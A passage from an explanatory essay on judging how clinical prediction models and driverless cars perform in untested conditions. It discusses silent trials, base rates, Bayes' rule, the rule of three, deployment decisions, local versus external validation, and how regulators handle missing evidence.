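Other systems performed as well as before, or only slightly worse. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a silent trial of 5,882 appointments over 13 months. The model relied heavily on whether staff had recorded a reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments without a recorded reason later fell from about 14% to 5–6%. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient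 similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts whether children with heart conditions will have a long hospital stay. It was 77.6% accurate over six months of silent use, consistent with its earlier test.

A silent trial also tests the whole system, including its connections to other software. *DEPLOYR* reports on 12 models that predict laboratory test results. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower in silent use than on past records, possibly because some information that appeared to be available in the records was not available when the models made their predictions. Labelling a sample of old records would not have revealed this problem.

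Silent trials are often the cheapest way to get direct evidence, because hospitals already record many outcomes, such as whether a patient kept an appointment. *AI as an intervention* contrasts them with randomised trials, which are expensive. But a silent trial cannot show how doctors would respond to the predictions or whether patients would benefit. Running a driving system silently while a person drives has a similar limit. If the system would have braked earlier than the driver, nobody can observe what the car behind would have done.

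## From "not validated" to "will fail": the argument examined

People who learn that nobody has tested a system in some condition often conclude that it will do worse there. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has validated this system in condition C.
2. Systems do worse in conditions where nobody has validated them.
3. Therefore, this system will do worse in condition C.

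The first premise is usually easy to check, but the second is doubtful. Testing a finished model does not change it, so the lack of a test cannot make it perform worse.

Systems often do worse in conditions missing from their training data, and the second premise probably sounds plausible because people have this in mind. But if the second premise is about missing training data, the first must also change, to say that the training data contained little or nothing like C. The lack of a test in C does not establish that, since developers may have trained a driving system on snowy roads without testing it on them.

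A similar slip appears in *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of models that predict which patients with heart attacks and related conditions will die in hospital. It found that 13 of 18 studies had validated their models only internally, on patients from the same source as the training data, and says that 72% of the models may be overfitted "due to the lack of external validation". But a model becomes overfitted during training, by learning accidents of its training data. A later test can reveal overfitting but cannot cause or prevent it. Internal validation is also the usual check for overfitting, as Van Calster and colleagues explain. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* more accurately says that without tests on outside data, it is "difficult to assess" whether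 the models can reliably support clinical decisions.

Even as a claim about training data, the second premise is not true of every system. For example, two of the ten Parkinson's models did better on new data. The premise needs the word "often", and then it supports only a conclusion about what is likely.

### Starting from a base rate

A better argument starts with how often similar systems have done worse. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that when researchers tested intensive-care models at new hospitals, 49.5% of the models lost more than 0.05 in AUROC, 45% changed by 0.05 or less, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. Someone who knows nothing else about an intensive-care model could use these figures as a first estimate of how it will do at its next hospital. A loss of more than 0.05 is nine times as likely as a gain of that size, but its probability is only about half. It is safer to predict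 at least a small loss, because almost half of the models lost more than 0.05 and some of the others must have lost a smaller amount, so most of them probably did at least slightly worse.

The estimate depends on which systems count as similar. In radiology, performance usually fell by 10% or less. For models that predict kidney injury in intensive care, AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. The review of those models links the falls to training on patients from a single hospital. A narrower group of systems resembles the one being assessed more closely, but it usually contains fewer tests.

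Facts about the particular system can then change the estimate. Suppose engineers inspect an untested intensive-care model to see whether it relies heavily on how often nurses take measurements, a habit that varies between hospitals. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of the models that go on to lose more than 0.05 rely on it, compared with 20% of all other models. By Bayes' rule,

P(outcome | finding) = P(finding | outcome) · P(outcome) / P(finding)

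For a large loss, this gives 0.60 × 0.495 / 0.398 = 75%, where 0.398 is the total probability of the finding (0.60 × 0.495 + 0.20 × 0.505).

| AUROC at the new hospital | Before the inspection | If the model relies on nurses' habits | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falls by more than 0.05** | 49.5% | 75% | 33% |
| **Changes by 0.05 or less** | 45% | 23% | 60% |
| **Rises by more than 0.05** | 5.5% | 3% | 7% |

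Nobody has tested the model at the new hospital in either case, yet the chance of a large loss is more than twice as high in one as in the other. The chances differ because the inspection concerns something that affects how the model performs.

### When a missing test is evidence

The absence of a test can sometimes be evidence too. The philosopher Elliott Sober analyses such cases with the law of likelihood, which states that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it would be more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. In one of his examples, finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one counts against it. The failure may be only very slight evidence, because people would seldom find such a fossil even if the hypothesis were true.

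By the same reasoning, a missing test counts against a system only if people are more likely to run or publish a test when the system works. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 500 are robust (they would do well at a new hospital) and 500 are fragile (they would do badly). The table compares a field where published tests are rare with one where they are routine.

| | Tests are rare | Tests are routine |
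|---|---|---|
| **Robust models with a published test** | 100 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| **Fragile models with a published test** | 50 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| **Models without a published test** | 400 robust, 450 fragile | 25 robust, 300 fragile |
| **Chance that a model without a test is fragile** | 53% | 92% |

Suppose half of all models are fragile, and robust models are twice as likely as fragile ones to have been externally validated. If external validation is rare, learning that a model lacks it raises the chance that the model is fragile only from 50% to 53%. If external validation is routine, the chance rises to 92%. Published research on intensive-care models resembles the first case, since about 85% of the studies had no external validation.

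Selective testing can distort estimates of the base rate of fragile models more than it changes what we can infer from a missing test. In the field where tests are rare, a reviewer who counted only published tests would find 50 of 150 models (33%) fragile, although the true share is 50%. Someone who suspects that researchers mostly test their best models should therefore raise their estimate of the base rate and give little weight to the missing test itself.

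A missing test can even count slightly in a system's favour. If a carmaker mainly tests conditions that worry its engineers, the lack of a test in light drizzle may mean that drizzle did not worry them.

Recalls of medical devices suggest that missing information is sometimes a bad sign. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This association does not show that the missing studies caused the recalls, because a careless company might both skip studies and make faulty products.

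Recalls are also uncommon. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), and 13 of those 43 had reported clinical performance studies. Even if devices with missing information were recalled at twice the overall rate, about nine in ten of them would not be recalled. A device that has not been recalled may still perform poorly at some hospitals.

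People also confuse a missing test with a test that was too small. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, advise readers who hear that there is "no evidence" of an effect to ask first whether there is any information at all. They describe a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their results were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

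A small test of a model can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at its original hospital and correctly diagnoses 34 of 40 patients (85%) at a new one. The fall is not statistically significant, so someone might report that the model "generalises". But the 95% confidence interval for the new hospital runs from about 71% to 93%, which is consistent with both no fall and a fall of 19 points.

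### No known failures

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system is safe because nobody knows of a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against it, using a rule that the statistician Hanley had explained in 1983. If each operation independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability of n operations without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

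(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%, after 300 trials without a failure. A carmaker would need three million trips without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They add that a higher limit in a small series does not mean the operation is more dangerous. Likewise, less testing of a machine-learning system leaves room for a higher failure rate but does not by itself make one more likely.

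The limit applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If a car completes 300 trips without a failure and 15 of them are in snow, the limit for all trips is 1%, but the limit for snow alone is about 18%. If none of the trips are in snow, the limit for snow is 100%, so a perfect record on dry roads doesn't bound the failure rate in snow unless something else connects the two conditions.

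The rule also assumes that people would notice every failure. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody has reported a burglary. The lack of reports is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare if the reports cover 99% of residents than if they cover 10%. Similarly, if a hospital notices only half of a model's serious mistakes, 300 cases without a known mistake give an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%. If nobody checks the model's answers, the lack of known mistakes is no evidence of safety.

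### Deciding whether to use an untested system

Someone can reasonably refuse to use a system without believing that it will fail. Suppose a hospital expects 100 deaths a year among a certain group of patients under current care. A new model would reduce the number to 90 if it works there. If it fails, it would raise the number to 160, because staff would trust its false reassurances. The hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the model works. It could also run the model silently for three months and then use it only if it works. (For simplicity, the trial always gives the right answer and costs nothing.)

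| Choice | Deaths in the first year if the model works (80%) | Deaths if it fails (20%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use the model at once** | 90 | 160 | 104 |
| **Keep current care** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Run a silent trial first** | 92.5 | 100 | 94 |

The silent trial is the best choice, and using the model at once is the worst. The model would probably work, but a failure would cause 60 deaths, while a success would prevent only 10. Immediate use is therefore better than current care only if the chance of failure is below one in seven.

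If the model works, each month of waiting also leads to almost one more death. At a clinic with no specialists, current care might lead to 120 deaths a year instead of 100. If the figures for the model stay the same, using it at once would lead to 104 expected deaths, which is much better than never using it. A three-month trial is still slightly better, at 102, but a six-month trial is worse, at 108. The hospital and the clinic can agree on how likely the model is to fail and still be right to make different decisions.

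This kind of harm has occurred in medicine before. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in patients who had had a heart attack. Taken together, the 24 trials showed that the treatment reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors took a long time to recognise its value because only five of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit individually. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to require positive evidence before accepting a new treatment, but they are less willing to accept a lack of evidence as a reason for inaction when a possible danger threatens public health.

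### Whether a model can ever be validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. The diagnoses used as correct answers can also vary. They cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52, so a model's measured accuracy depends partly on whose diagnoses the testers use. Good performance in tens of varied places would be reassuring, they write, but would still not guarantee success in the next place.

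If "validated" requires a guarantee, no model is validated for the next place it is used, so the first premise of the original argument is always true. The argument would then predict failure even for a model with an excellent record at many hospitals, which is plainly too strong. Such a record is useful even though it doesn't guarantee success. If a model does well at all of 30 hospitals chosen at random from a large group, then by the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of hospitals in that group where it would do badly is about 10%.

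Other statisticians also object to the word "validated" but still want external validation. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it unhelpful and arguably misleading to describe a model as "validated" just because someone has conducted a validation study, since the model may have done badly in it. They advise developers to use all their data to build the model and leave external validation to later studies with data that represent the intended patients. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, agree that no tool is ever "fully validated" but consider external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed. Van Calster co-authored both articles, so these opinions are not independent.

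*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) questions the goal of making a model work everywhere. In its example, hospital A builds a system that predicts which patients will catch a contagious infection, and a prospective study shows that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. The system then does badly at hospital B, because it had learned patterns that depended on hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use, and hospital B has no such programme. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to stop using the system. They also suggest that it might work at hospital C, a neighbour with very similar practices.

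On this view, a rule that depends on local circumstances can be useful while those circumstances last. Futoma and colleagues argue that demanding a universal model often produces one that is mediocre at many hospitals instead of excellent at one. They accept that hospital A would have to update its system if it ended the antibiotic programme, so its staff need to know why the system works. They also want models to generalise broadly when researchers use them to study a disease itself, because the findings should not depend on a hospital's equipment.

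Rockenschaub and colleagues agree that a model built only for its own hospital need not work elsewhere, but say that developers rarely have such a limited aim. Most models could end up at many hospitals, so it makes sense to judge them at many hospitals.

Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) quotes Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, as saying that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone. For other models, he suggests that hospitals share recipes for building local versions. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Biological measurements still come from particular machines, and Futoma and colleagues list genetic differences between populations among the reasons a model may not carry over.

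Shah also co-wrote *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* with Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023). They want each hospital instead to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly. They point out that external tests often use whatever data are available, which may not represent the next hospital's patients. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients and care differ between those cities.

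*All models are local* (2023), a longer version of their article, uses Epic's sepsis model as an example. The company reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64, and Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients. Youssef and colleagues also doubt that a hospital could skip its own test if a model had done well on similar patients elsewhere. They argue that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

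Local testing is the most direct way to learn how a model performs at a particular hospital, but it cannot always replace evidence from elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. A small hospital that treats 1,000 relevant patients a year, 2% of whom have the outcome, would need five years to collect 100 cases. By then its patients and treatments might have changed.

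Repeated testing also becomes harder once staff act on a model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and doctors respond with early treatment that prevents half the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to predict twice as many cases as it should. If engineers halve its predictions to correct this, doctors may stop treating such patients early, in which case 40 of the next 100 will develop sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

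### Who has to provide the evidence

When evidence is missing, regulators have to decide whether to allow a system until someone shows that it is harmful, or forbid it until someone shows that it is acceptable.

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not have to run a prospective study of its clinical effectiveness. The existing product may itself have little evidence behind it, so later devices based on it can have the same gap. The De Novo route, for new kinds of device, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

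How much evidence regulators expect also depends on what a device is for. Si and colleagues compare likely classifications in several jurisdictions, where a higher class generally means stricter requirements. A web-based calculator of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke would probably be in class I, the lowest, in Great Britain and class IIa in the European Union, and it might be exempt in the United States. A system that automatically warns of sepsis and recommends treatment would probably be in class IIa or IIb in Great Britain, IIb in the European Union and II in the United States. The sepsis system is classed higher because its mistakes could do more harm, not because regulators believe it is more likely to fail.

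Regulators generally authorise a device for an intended use, such as warning of sepsis in hospital patients, rather than for particular hospitals. A hospital can therefore usually buy the device and use it for that purpose even if nobody has tested it there. Unless the hospital or the manufacturer chooses to run a local test, the first evidence of how it performs there may come from real patients.

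Rules for driverless cars tend to work the other way. The rules California adopted in 2018 required a manufacturer that wanted to deploy such cars to specify their operational design domain. It also had to identify common conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the cars could not operate reliably, and certify that they could not drive themselves outside the domain. A condition left out of the domain is off limits until the manufacturer makes the case for adding it.

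One justification for this stricter approach is that a driverless car has nobody on board to correct a mistake, while a doctor can overrule a sepsis alarm. Another is that passengers can often travel another way when it snows. Both depend on circumstances, since doctors may trust an alarm too much and a stranded passenger may have no other transport.

Both kinds of rule also depend on how precisely they describe the permitted conditions. An intended use that covers "adults in hospital", for example, includes patients unlike any in a device's tests. A manufacturer may exclude snow from a car's operating limits because it knows the car drives badly in snow, because it hasn't tested the car there, or because it doesn't plan to offer rides in snowy cities. An operating limit therefore doesn't prove that the car would fail outside it.
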